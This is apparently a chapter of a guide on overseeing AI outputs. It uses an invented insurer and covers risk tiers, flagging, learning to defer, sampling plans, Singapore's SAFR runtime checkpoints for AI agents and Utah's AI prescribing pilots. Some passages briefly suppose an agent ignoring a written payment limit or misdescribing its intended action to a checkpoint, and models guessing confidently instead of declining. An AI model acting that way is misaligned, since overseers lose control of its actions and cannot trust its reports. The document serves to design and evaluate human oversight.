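The argument applies to influence as well as money. Relins and Birks warn that a model may describe people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed" when they behave similarly. If the insurer's model did this in thousands of notes on customers' calls, each note might look reasonable, but handlers could still come to distrust some customers more than others. An expert who reviewed the notes one at a time would be unlikely to notice, so someone would have to compare many notes about similar calls.

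SR 26-2 advises banks to assess risk in aggregate, including the risk that several models share the same assumptions or data. The insurer's 100 uses share an entire model, so its register should list the uses that depend on each model, and somebody should look for errors that appear in several of them, even if all are in the low tier. Relins and Birks are right that a firm has to keep overseeing low-tier uses after sorting them, although they don't measure how often low-stakes outputs do serious harm.

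### Scoring too low and too high

Even people who try to classify uses honestly often disagree. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, a 2023 study by the German initiative appliedAI, examined 106 business uses of AI under a draft of the EU AI Act. It classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 percent. The draft's wording caused part of the difficulty, but a firm's own criteria are unlikely to be clearer than a law's. Government Communications adds that without structured criteria, office politics and headlines tend to influence how people rate risks.

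Departments also have reasons to score their own tools as low-risk. The department that wants a tool usually fills in the form, because it knows the most about the tool. A high score means waiting for an expert who is already overbooked, while a low score lets the department start right away. Kang lists evasion of the classification among the threats to the scheme, along with registers that go out of date. Whole firms face the same pressure. In its letter, ASIFMA asks MAS not to require documentation for choosing low-risk AI and to let such uses skip some of the testing. These requests are reasonable if the uses really are low-risk, but granting them would give firms more reason to label a use low-risk.

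A New York City law suggests what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. It applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs does. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18. This doesn't show how many broke the law, because an outsider can't tell which of the others had no such tool, which had classified theirs as exempt and which had ignored the rule.

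Misclassifying a single use can matter a good deal. The insurer's low-tier uses each produce an average of 250 outputs a week. If one of them belongs in the high tier, about 250 outputs a week go out without the expert approval they need, and the high tier should contain about 650 outputs a week, not 400.

Scoring too high also does harm. Kang's rule of choosing the stricter tier when in doubt is sound for one use, but each use moved up adds to the experts' workload. Suppose the insurer is unsure about three middle-tier uses in staffed fields, each with 150 outputs a week, and moves them all up. The experts now have 750 high-tier outputs to check instead of 300, and still have time for only 200. The share they check falls from 67 to 27 percent, and the outputs that most needed a check are now more likely to go unchecked. The insurer should treat the stricter tier as temporary in these cases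 and set a date by which someone must decide the right tier.

Departments are less tempted to score low if someone outside the department confirms the score. The insurer can also check the distribution of scores. If many uses score 1 on severity and 2 on everything else, the highest scores that still count as low risk, some departments have probably worked backwards from the tier they wanted.

The most direct remedy is to audit the low tier. An auditor picks uses at random, talks to the people who work with them, reads a few outputs and traces where they go. The auditor is checking whether each use is in the right tier, rather than sampling outputs to estimate an error rate. Suppose six of the insurer's 60 low-tier uses belong higher up. An audit of ten uses has a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the six. If the insurer audits ten different uses every quarter, it will cover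 40 in a year and should find four of the six. At an hour each, the audits take 40 hours a year, or one week of its experts' review time.

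## Choosing which outputs an expert reviews

After tiering, the invented insurer has 300 high-tier outputs a week in its staffed fields, but its experts have time to check only 100 to 200 of them. Unless the insurer hires more experts or gives up some uses, it has to release some outputs unread, though it can choose which ones the experts check.

In targeted review, experts read only the outputs selected by a rule, a warning sign or a random draw. A flag is a signal that sends an output to a reviewer before anyone uses it.

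Reviewers who get no rule for choosing outputs will make up their own. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 student answers. Many tried to check them all, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others checked borderline marks or the kinds of answer they thought the AI would misjudge. Some chose the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Participants felt better about these selective approaches, but an insurer can't let its experts choose which claims to review by how much they enjoy them.

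### Fixed triggers and warning signs

A fixed trigger flags every output with a certain feature, whether or not anything about it looks wrong. The insurer might flag every payment above £10,000, every action it cannot undo (such as sending a damaged car to be scrapped), and every letter to a customer recorded as vulnerable. These triggers are easy to explain and audit. They should use the original records, because the model's output may contain the mistake the trigger is meant to expose. If the model drops a zero and turns a £12,000 claim into £1,200, a trigger based on the model's figure won't flag it.

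Besides fixed triggers, which select outputs where a mistake would have serious consequences, a firm can use warning signs that an output is more likely than others to be wrong. One such sign is novelty, meaning that a case differs from those on which the firm tested the model. Examples are the insurer's first claim for a fire in an electric car's battery and a surveyor's report three times the usual length. Software can compare each new case with past ones and flag the least similar. It can also monitor for drift, a gradual change in the cases as a whole. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, warn that a model's performance can decline after such a change while standard operational measures, such as processor and memory use, stay normal. They reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and related controls and found that many proposed a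 design or prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic conditions.

Low confidence is another warning sign. A model's confidence is an estimate of the probability that its answer is right, and it is calibrated if, say, about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. A firm can estimate confidence even for a model it can't inspect, by asking the same question several times and counting how many answers reach the same conclusion, whatever their wording. If the insurer has the model assess a claim ten times and nine assessments recommend payment, the confidence in payment is 90 percent. Ten answers cost more than one, but usually far less than 12 minutes of an expert's time.

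The insurer can combine the two kinds of flag by multiplying the chance of a mistake by its cost. A 1 percent chance of a mistake on a £20,000 claim gives an expected loss of £200, while a 20 percent chance on a £500 claim gives £100. An expert should review the larger claim first, even though a mistake on it seems less likely.

The insurer must also decide whether to flag every output above a certain level of risk or only the riskiest 100 each week. A fixed number keeps the experts' workload predictable, but it hides any rise in the number of risky outputs. If a faulty update makes 250 outputs doubtful, the experts still receive 100 and may notice nothing unusual. The insurer should therefore also record how many outputs exceeded the risk level at which it would want a review.

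### What flagging adds

The benefit of targeted review depends on two numbers:

share of errors stopped = share of errors flagged × catch rate

Suppose 15 of the insurer's 300 outputs are wrong. This 5 percent error rate is higher than the 2 percent used to compare the tiers. The insurer flags 100 outputs, which include 12 of the 15 errors (80 percent), and its experts spot 70 percent of the errors they are shown. They stop 80 percent × 70 percent = 56 percent of the errors, or 8.4 a week on average. If they checked 100 outputs at random, they would on average see five errors and stop 3.5.

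Reading all 300 outputs with the same care would stop 10.5 errors, so reviewing only the flagged outputs gives the insurer 80 percent of that benefit for a third of the work. The insurer could also spread the same 20 hours over all 300, at four minutes each. This would be better than reviewing only the flagged outputs if, and only if, the experts still caught more than 56 percent of errors with a third of the time per output.

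The 70 percent has to be the catch rate for flagged outputs, which may differ from the rate for ordinary ones. Reviewers may look harder when they know an output is suspect, but cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. So the insurer should seed errors among both flagged and ordinary outputs.

Errors in the unflagged outputs are harder to count. In this example, three of the 200 outputs that nobody reads are wrong, and the insurer would learn of them only through complaints or by checking a random sample of unflagged outputs.

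### Learning to defer

Flagging a case for review helps little if the reviewer is no better at judging it than the model. Learning-to-defer methods account for this. They use past decisions to estimate how likely the model and each available person are to be right about a case, then assign the case to whichever is most likely to be right. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) contrast this with the older method of rejection, which hands a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is too low.

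The two methods can disagree. Suppose the insurer's fraud team receives three claims, and a simple rejection rule passes on anything below 80 percent confidence:

| Claim | Model right | Analyst right | Rejection rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible staged collision, £2,000 | 70% | 90% | Analyst | Analyst |
| Repair invoice in Estonian, £3,000 | 60% | 50% | Analyst | Model |
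| Shop fire, £20,000 | 85% | 97% | Model | Analyst |

The rejection rule wastes the analyst's time on an invoice they can't read and keeps the fire claim from someone who would probably judge it better.

Limited hours also affect which claim the analyst should review. If the analyst has time for only one and all mistakes cost the same, the collision should come first, because the analyst's judgment improves accuracy by 20 percentage points there and only 12 for the fire. But if a mistake costs the value of the claim, the analyst saves an expected £400 on the collision and £2,400 on the fire. Alves and colleagues point out that without a limit on hours, an expert who was better than the model at everything would receive every case. They tested their method, which accounts for each person's workload and for unequal costs, on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, and it reduced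 the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4 percent. They simulated the analysts because they had no large set of cases that several experts had judged, and an insurer with a handful of reviewers would face the same shortage. Most work in this area studies only one model and one human, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026).

When flagged answers queue for expert review, each additional flag delays the cases behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out when a flag is still worthwhile. Let h be the share of answers at a given confidence level that are right, c the loss from releasing a wrong answer, and M the loss from adding one more review, including the delay to later cases. The system should send an answer at that confidence level to an expert if c(1 − h) > M, or equivalently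 if h < 1 − M/c.

If a wrong answer costs the insurer £500 and a review costs £10, an expert with no queue should review every answer that is less than 98 percent likely to be right. If the queue is so long that adding a case causes £90 of delay, the total cost of a review, M, rises to £100 and the threshold falls to 80 percent. An answer with a 90 percent chance of being right would then be reviewed on a quiet day but sent out unreviewed on a busy one. This minimises the insurer's total costs, but it would be hard to justify to a customer who wrote in on the busy day. The insurer could reasonably let the threshold for warning signs vary with the queue while keeping its fixed triggers the same every day.

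Saketos and colleagues also show why such a system can overestimate the model's accuracy. It learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If the first few answers reviewed at some confidence level happen to be correct, the system may stop sending those answers to experts and never get the evidence to correct its estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by starting with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and flagging more answers until enough reviews have come back. In tests on mathematics and medical questions, taking the queue into account made a substantial difference when experts could not keep up, but none when they could clear each question before the next arrived. The method assumes that experts are always right, so it overstates the benefit of review for a firm whose reviewers catch 70 percent of errors.

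None of these methods gives reviewers expertise they lack. A flagged summary of a doctor's report would still go to a claims handler, who may be less likely than the model to be right.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested selection by confidence on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct. They then built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that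 verdict, which could range from 50 to 100 percent.

In the first round, 475 people recruited online judged the sentences without AI help. They were less accurate than the AI, even when the researchers took the majority view of the five or six people who had judged each sentence. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less. On those, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent. Using the human verdict for these 280 and the AI's for the rest gave a better result than either alone:

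| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Individual people, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

A firm will rarely have five reviewers for one output. In the second round, individuals working without help judged 67.3 percent of the low-confidence sentences correctly. At that rate, assigning one person to each of these sentences would have brought overall accuracy to about 88.7 percent, one percentage point above the AI alone.

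The second round compared nine ways of helping people with these difficult sentences. Only one, showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy, from 67.3 to 73.3 percent. People who saw this evidence did better than unaided people when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3 against 71.3 percent) and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts made correct judgments 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Another 264 people then judged the sentences with the evidence alone, and using their majority view for the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent.

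This advantage did not last. In a later round, unaided individuals judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent in the first. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. People who have learned to find good sources gain little from a list of them, and they have more to lose from a verdict that is wrong two times in five. Participants in the later round also judged only about half as many sentences an hour, so extra time may explain some of the improvement. Practice may also have raised the 91.3 percent figure, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

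Routing by confidence continued to help, and reached 90.3 percent in the last round without any assistance. But the researchers chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. The study also used short factual sentences and online workers, who could look things up. An insurer's experts are probably closer to the practised participants in the last round, and might gain nothing from a list of quotations.

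The finding about verdicts is harder to apply to a drafted letter, because the letter itself is the model's verdict. But the insurer could give an expert the documents for a flagged claim, with the passages the model relied on, ask for a decision, and only then show the draft. This takes longer than approving a draft, so the insurer would have to reserve it for a small number of flagged claims.

### Risk scores in breast screening

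A large trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, provides stronger evidence that software can direct expert attention safely. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), AI software gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, or 45 percent fewer, which is close to the 44 percent reduction the trial measured.

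*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
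|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, as it was designed to. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. It adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Because the software both chose the number of readers and helped them look for cancer, the trial can't separate the two effects.

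The MASAI software scores one kind of image for one purpose, and its developers could compare the scores with the diagnoses that followed. The clinic eventually learns from a biopsy or a later cancer whether a low score was right. A general-purpose model has no such score. If the insurer built one from repeated answers, a confidence of 90 percent might mean 97 percent accuracy for repair estimates and 70 percent for fraud assessments, so the insurer would have to calibrate the score separately for each use. In many uses, the insurer would never learn whether the outputs it released were right.

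At least one expert also read every examination in the trial, and the software determined only whether a second expert would read it. The insurer has to decide whether an expert reviews an output at all. MASAI therefore supports using a well-tested risk score to divide up expert attention, but it doesn't show that a firm can safely leave low-scoring outputs without expert review.

### Checks before an agent acts

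An expert can review a letter before it is sent, but a firm that lets an AI agent pay claims wants most payments to go through at once. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, with banks and technology companies, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a paper that describes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Fintech News Singapore lists settling insurance claims among the actions SAFR could cover, alongside payments, trading orders and credit approvals.

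Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* describes the four parts of the checkpoint. The system first verifies that the action comes from a registered agent. It then looks up the applicable rules, which may come from regulation, company policy, the product or the customer's instructions. A component called the disposition engine compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes. Finally, the system records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

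For an agent that settles small motor claims, the insurer might set the outcomes like this:

| Proposed payment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| £300 for a windscreen, to a garage the insurer knows | Auto-execute: the payment goes through |
| £300 for a windscreen, to a garage added yesterday | Observe: the payment goes through, but the system marks it for monitoring |
| £6,000 for a damaged engine | Escalate: a person decides |
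| £300 on a policy that ended last month | Deny: the system blocks the payment |

This is a way to enforce fixed triggers. If the agent ignores a written instruction not to pay more than £5,000, a checkpoint can still stop the payment. But the rules mostly concern authority and limits, so a £300 payment for damage that the policy doesn't cover may satisfy every rule and still be wrong. The checkpoint also needs accurate information. In one version of SAFR, the agent itself records what it intends to do and why. In another, a gateway intercepts the agent's actual requests to other systems, which better protects the insurer if the agent describes its action wrongly.

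Companies including Visa, Mastercard and the insurer Manulife supplied examples for the paper. The examples illustrate how the checks could work but don't measure how many bad actions the checks stop. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. An expert still has to judge each escalated payment, so if the insurer sets the agent's limits too low, its experts will receive more cases than they can read.

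### Errors without warning signs

Selecting outputs by warning signs works only if wrong outputs tend to have them, and many do not. In the DeepMind study, the AI made about 236 mistakes. The 280 low-confidence sentences flagged for review were 15 percent of all sentences but contained about 111 of the mistakes, or 47 percent, which is three times the share expected by chance. The other 125 mistakes were in sentences where the AI's confidence was higher, and no human saw them. They made up about three-quarters of the mistakes that remained after people used the evidence to correct what they could.

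Repeated answers reveal errors that vary between attempts, but not an error that the model makes every time. Suppose the model treats all windscreens alike, so its replacement estimates leave out the cost of recalibrating the driver-assistance camera behind the glass. Ten estimates will agree, and all will be too low. Saketos and colleagues likewise caution that agreement does not guarantee a correct answer.

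A model can also warn the user directly by replying that it doesn't know. How often models do this varies widely. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It argues that ordinary tests encourage guessing because they reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones. Its benchmark therefore also measures a "hallucination rate". This is the share of the questions a model does not answer correctly to which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The lowest rate in *All evaluations*, the firm's overview of its results, was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B.

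Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 hard questions correctly. The first guesses on 51 percent of the remaining 400 and gives 204 wrong answers that look like right ones. The second guesses on 1 percent and gives only four wrong answers, but it declines 396 questions, which someone else has to answer. A low guessing rate is therefore more useful to a firm that has experts to take over than to one that hoped to do without them. It also doesn't show that a model knows more, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

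These figures probably overstate the problem for an insurer, because the benchmark asks difficult factual questions, while a claims tool is usually given the relevant documents. Some guesses would also change if the firm asked again, so comparing repeated answers could still flag them. But the figures show that a flag can stop working when the model changes. A firm that relied on GPT-6 Astra to decline to answer, and then switched to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol, might see fewer flags and wrongly conclude that the outputs had improved.

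The insurer's earlier calculation assumed that flagging 100 of its 300 outputs would include 12 of the 15 errors. The result changes quickly if more of the errors are confident ones:

| Errors among the 100 flagged outputs | Errors stopped at a 70% catch rate | Errors that go out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 12.9 |

Seven of 15 is roughly the share of errors that DeepMind's flags included, though those flags covered a smaller part of the total. Flagging is no better than choosing at random with five, and worse with three, which could happen if the model errs mainly in short, routine claims while the flags go to long and unusual ones. In all four rows, the experts would have much the same experience of reading difficult cases and finding some errors.

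Once somebody discovers an error in an output that the model gave with high confidence, however, the insurer can often add a fixed trigger for expert review. If a garage complains that an estimate left out the camera recalibration, the insurer can flag every windscreen claim for a car with such a camera, even when the model's confidence is high, until the insurer has corrected the instructions and checked that the estimates are right.

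## How many outputs to check and when to check fewer

The insurer learned that its windscreen estimates were too low only because a garage complained. A customer who receives £200 too much for a broken fence has no reason to complain, so the insurer has to check a random sample of unflagged outputs to find out what its flags miss. The sample has to be random to represent the rest of the unflagged outputs.

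Software, not the experts, should choose which outputs to check. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011), an overview of inspection methods for production lines, gives three ways to draw the sample: take each item with a fixed probability, take every nth item, or take one at random from each run of n. Taking every tenth item would be risky for an insurer whose claims system sends out work in batches of ten, because every tenth claim might be of the same kind. The randomly chosen outputs should go into the same queue as the flagged ones, with no label to tell them apart, so that reviewers check both equally carefully.

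The insurer's experts can check at most 200 outputs a week, and 100 of those checks go to flagged outputs. The insurer uses the other 100 checks on outputs from the four staffed fields: 60 on the 200 unflagged high-tier outputs, 30 on the middle tier and 10 on the low tier.

Over five weeks, the experts find 42 errors among the 500 flagged outputs. Suppose they also find three in the 300 random high-tier checks. Since they spot 70 percent of errors, the random sample probably contained about 4.3, which implies about 14 in the 1,000 unflagged outputs it came from. By the same reasoning, the flagged outputs contained about 60 errors, or 81 percent of the estimated total of 74. The insurer could not estimate this share without the random checks, but with only three errors in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 95 percent.

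### The rule of three

If the 300 random checks find nothing, the error rate could still be above zero. Suppose a share p of the outputs is wrong and reviewers spot every error. One check then finds nothing with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all find nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that would still produce such a clean run one time in 20, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

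Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, the insurer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent, meaning that a higher rate would produce a clean run that long less than one time in 20.

If reviewers catch only 70 percent of errors, the chance that a given check finds one is 0.7p. The 1 percent limit then applies to 0.7p, so the limit on p is 1.4 percent, or 14 errors in the 1,000 unflagged outputs. If reviewers find one error in the sample, the 3/n limit rises to about 4.7/n. The limit on p is then 1.6 percent with perfect reviewers and 2.3 percent with the insurer's.

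| Tier | Checks in five weeks | Limit if all are clean | Limit at a 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, unflagged | 300 | 1% | 1.4% |
| Middle | 150 | 2% | 2.9% |
| Low | 50 | 6% | 8.6% |

These limits apply to averages, which can hide one bad use. If the 300 high-tier checks are split evenly among the four staffed fields, motor claims get 75, and finding no errors in those only puts the error rate below 4 percent. If 15 middle-tier uses are in staffed fields, each gets ten checks in five weeks. Ten checks without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26 percent. The rule of three would give 30 percent, but it is only accurate for small error rates. The insurer could wait longer to collect more checks per use, but the use may change in the meantime.

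### Dividing the checks among use cases

The insurer puts most of its random checks in the high tier because mistakes cost most there. It can divide them further among use cases with a rule from survey statistics. To estimate the total cost of errors as precisely as possible with a fixed number of checks, it should make the number for each use proportional to

N × c × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of outputs, c the cost of a mistake and p the share expected to be wrong. The square root measures how uncertain the result of a single check is. It is zero if every output is sure to be right and largest if half are wrong.

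Suppose the insurer had 60 checks for three uses:

| Use case | Outputs a week | Cost of a mistake | Expected share wrong | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for car repairs | 150 | £2,000 | 2% | 22 |
| New tool for assessing suspected fraud | 50 | £5,000 | 10% | 38 |
| Notes of customers' phone calls | 250 | £5 | 2% | 0 |

The fraud tool produces a third as many outputs as the repair tool but gets nearly twice as many checks, partly because it is new and the insurer expects it to make more errors. If checks on its first few hundred outputs find few errors, the insurer can lower the error rate it expects and move some of the checks to other uses.

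The insurer should still check some phone notes, because the costs and error rates in the table are guesses, and it won't discover that it guessed wrong unless someone looks. Every use in a staffed field should therefore get a few checks a year, whatever the formula gives. If the insurer already knows that a third of a tool's outputs are wrong, it should fix or stop the tool instead of using experts' time to measure the error rate more precisely.

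### Correcting a machine's marks

A model grader, which is an AI model that judges a model's outputs, could mark every middle-tier output for far less than an expert would cost. But the grader makes mistakes too, and an error rate based on its marks alone could be badly off. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small expert sample to correct the machine's marks:

corrected error rate = grader's rate for all outputs + (experts' rate − grader's rate) in the sample

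Suppose the staffed fields produce 15,000 middle-tier outputs in five weeks and the grader marks 8 percent of them as wrong. Experts check 150 at random and find 15 errors, or 10 percent. The grader had marked 14 of the same 150 as wrong, or 9.3 percent. These were 12 of the 15 errors and two good outputs. The grader's rate was therefore about 0.7 percentage points too low in the sample, and adding that to 8 percent gives a corrected rate of 8.7 percent for all 15,000.

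With the grader, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the expert sample alone. Without the grader, the experts would need to check about 400 outputs to get the same margin.

The method helps only if the grader disagrees with the experts less often than the outputs are wrong. Here it disagreed on 3.3 percent of the sample, and 10 percent of the outputs were wrong. If only 2 percent were wrong and the grader still disagreed on 3.3 percent, adding its marks would make the estimate less precise. A refinement of the method limits this loss by giving less weight to a poor grader. The sample must also be random, since the grader may make different mistakes on flagged outputs than on the rest. The method cannot correct the experts' own mistakes, so if they miss 30 percent of the errors, the corrected error rate will be too low.

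### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Once a use has a good record, the insurer will want to check it less often. Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a rule for this in 1943. It was meant for factories, where items come off a line one after another. As Hryniewicz describes it, the inspector:

1. checks every item until i in a row are good;
2. then checks only a fraction f, chosen without bias;
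3. returns to checking every item as soon as one of those turns out to be bad.

With i = 50 and f = 10 percent, an insurer would check every output until 50 in a row were right and then check one in ten. The share it checks in the long run depends on the error rate p. A spell of full checking lasts (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p(1 − p)ⁱ) outputs on average, and a spell of sampling lasts 1/(fp). At an error rate of 2 percent, that is about 87 outputs, all checked, followed by 500, of which 50 are checked. The experts thus check 137 of every 587 outputs, or 23 percent. In general, the share is

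F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

At a 10 percent error rate, the share of outputs checked rises to 96 percent, because runs of 50 good outputs become rare. Under this plan, experts spend more time on bad work, and nobody needs to know the error rate in advance.

Dodge also calculated how many bad items get through if the inspector replaces each one found with a good one. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who catches 70 percent of errors:

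| Outputs wrong at first | Checked, perfect reviewer | Still wrong after review | Checked, 70% catch rate | Still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% | 14% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 81% | 4.4% |

With a perfect reviewer, the average share of outputs still wrong after checking is at most about 2.2 percent, however bad the model is. This limit is the main reason to use the plan, but it doesn't hold when reviewers miss errors, because missed errors get through even under full checking and let the insurer return to sampling too soon. Before adopting the plan, the insurer should plant known errors in the outputs and measure what share its reviewers catch.

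The 2.2 percent ceiling also assumes that the error rate stays constant. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a ceiling without this assumption, but a higher one. Hryniewicz gives it as (1/f − 1) / (1/f + i), which is 15 percent for the insurer's settings. To reach it, the model would have to produce only good outputs during full checking and only bad ones during sampling. Hryniewicz considers a sudden jump from an acceptable error rate to an unacceptable one much more realistic. If the insurer is checking one output in ten when the error rate jumps to 10 percent, about 100 outputs will go by before a perfect reviewer finds an error, and about nine other bad outputs will have gone out by then.

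Returning to full checking after a single error is harsh, and in a factory the frequent switching caused organisational problems. In 1951, Dodge and his colleague Torrey proposed a version in which the inspector continues sampling after an error and returns to full checking only if another turns up within the next k items, with k usually equal to i. This version reacts slowly to a sudden decline in quality, so they added another in which the inspector also checks the four items right after the error. Other statisticians later proposed lowering the fraction checked in several steps as the record improves.

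An insurer may not have the hours to return to full checking. A use with 60 outputs a week would need 12 hours of checks, and each staffed field has only ten available. The insurer would have to hold back some outputs, or do the work without the model, until the experts caught up. Releasing unchecked outputs because the experts were busy would mean sampling when the plan calls for full checking.

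### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a similar reduction in oversight with real patients. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and those for the next 400 afterwards. For later patients, a doctor checks only a sample. HealthDay describes this as a monthly check of at least 10 percent, while 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample.

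Two other companies' pilots cover renewals of existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages of Doctronic's pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce describes the stages of Legion's, which covers psychiatric medicines.

| Company | Doctor approves before release | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
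|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | Weekly or monthly sample |
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |

Doctors must also agree with Legion on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, so a system that doctors would disagree with 3.6 percent of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in 20. Doctronic's early results would not have met Legion's standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months, when the pilot was still in its first stage. The article cautions that the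 sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because automation bias can inflate it and some disagreements matter much more than others. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk".

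### What 500 cases can show about rare harm

By the rule of three, 100 cases without a serious error put the rate of such errors below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, and 500 put it below 0.6 percent. Samples of this size are useful for finding common faults, such as a system that often picks too strong a cream, but not for ruling out rare disasters. If one prescription in 10,000 did grave harm, there would be a 95 percent chance of seeing no such harm in the first 500. To put the rate below one in 10,000, Nolla would need 30,000 cases without grave harm.

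KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's chief medical adviser, the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Even if the system had handled all of them correctly, the test would only put the error rate below about one in 3,300 for patients like those in the test cases. Sampling prescriptions later would be a slow way to find rarer errors. If one prescription in 10,000 is harmful and doctors check 10 percent, a harmful one will appear in their sample about once in every 100,000 prescriptions.

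For rare harm, limits on what the AI can do matter more than the number of cases reviewed. Nolla's system can choose only from eight acne medicines applied to the skin, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Doctronic's draft list included apixaban, a blood thinner, and a wrong decision about it could cause a stroke or serious bleeding. The number of problem-free cases that is enough for acne medicines may therefore be much too small for Doctronic, even though Doctronic's stages are longer.

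Reports from patients can also reveal harm that a doctor reading a prescription wouldn't see, such as an allergic reaction a week later. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. An insurer could similarly ask claims staff to report any serious complaint about an AI-assisted decision on the day it arrives.

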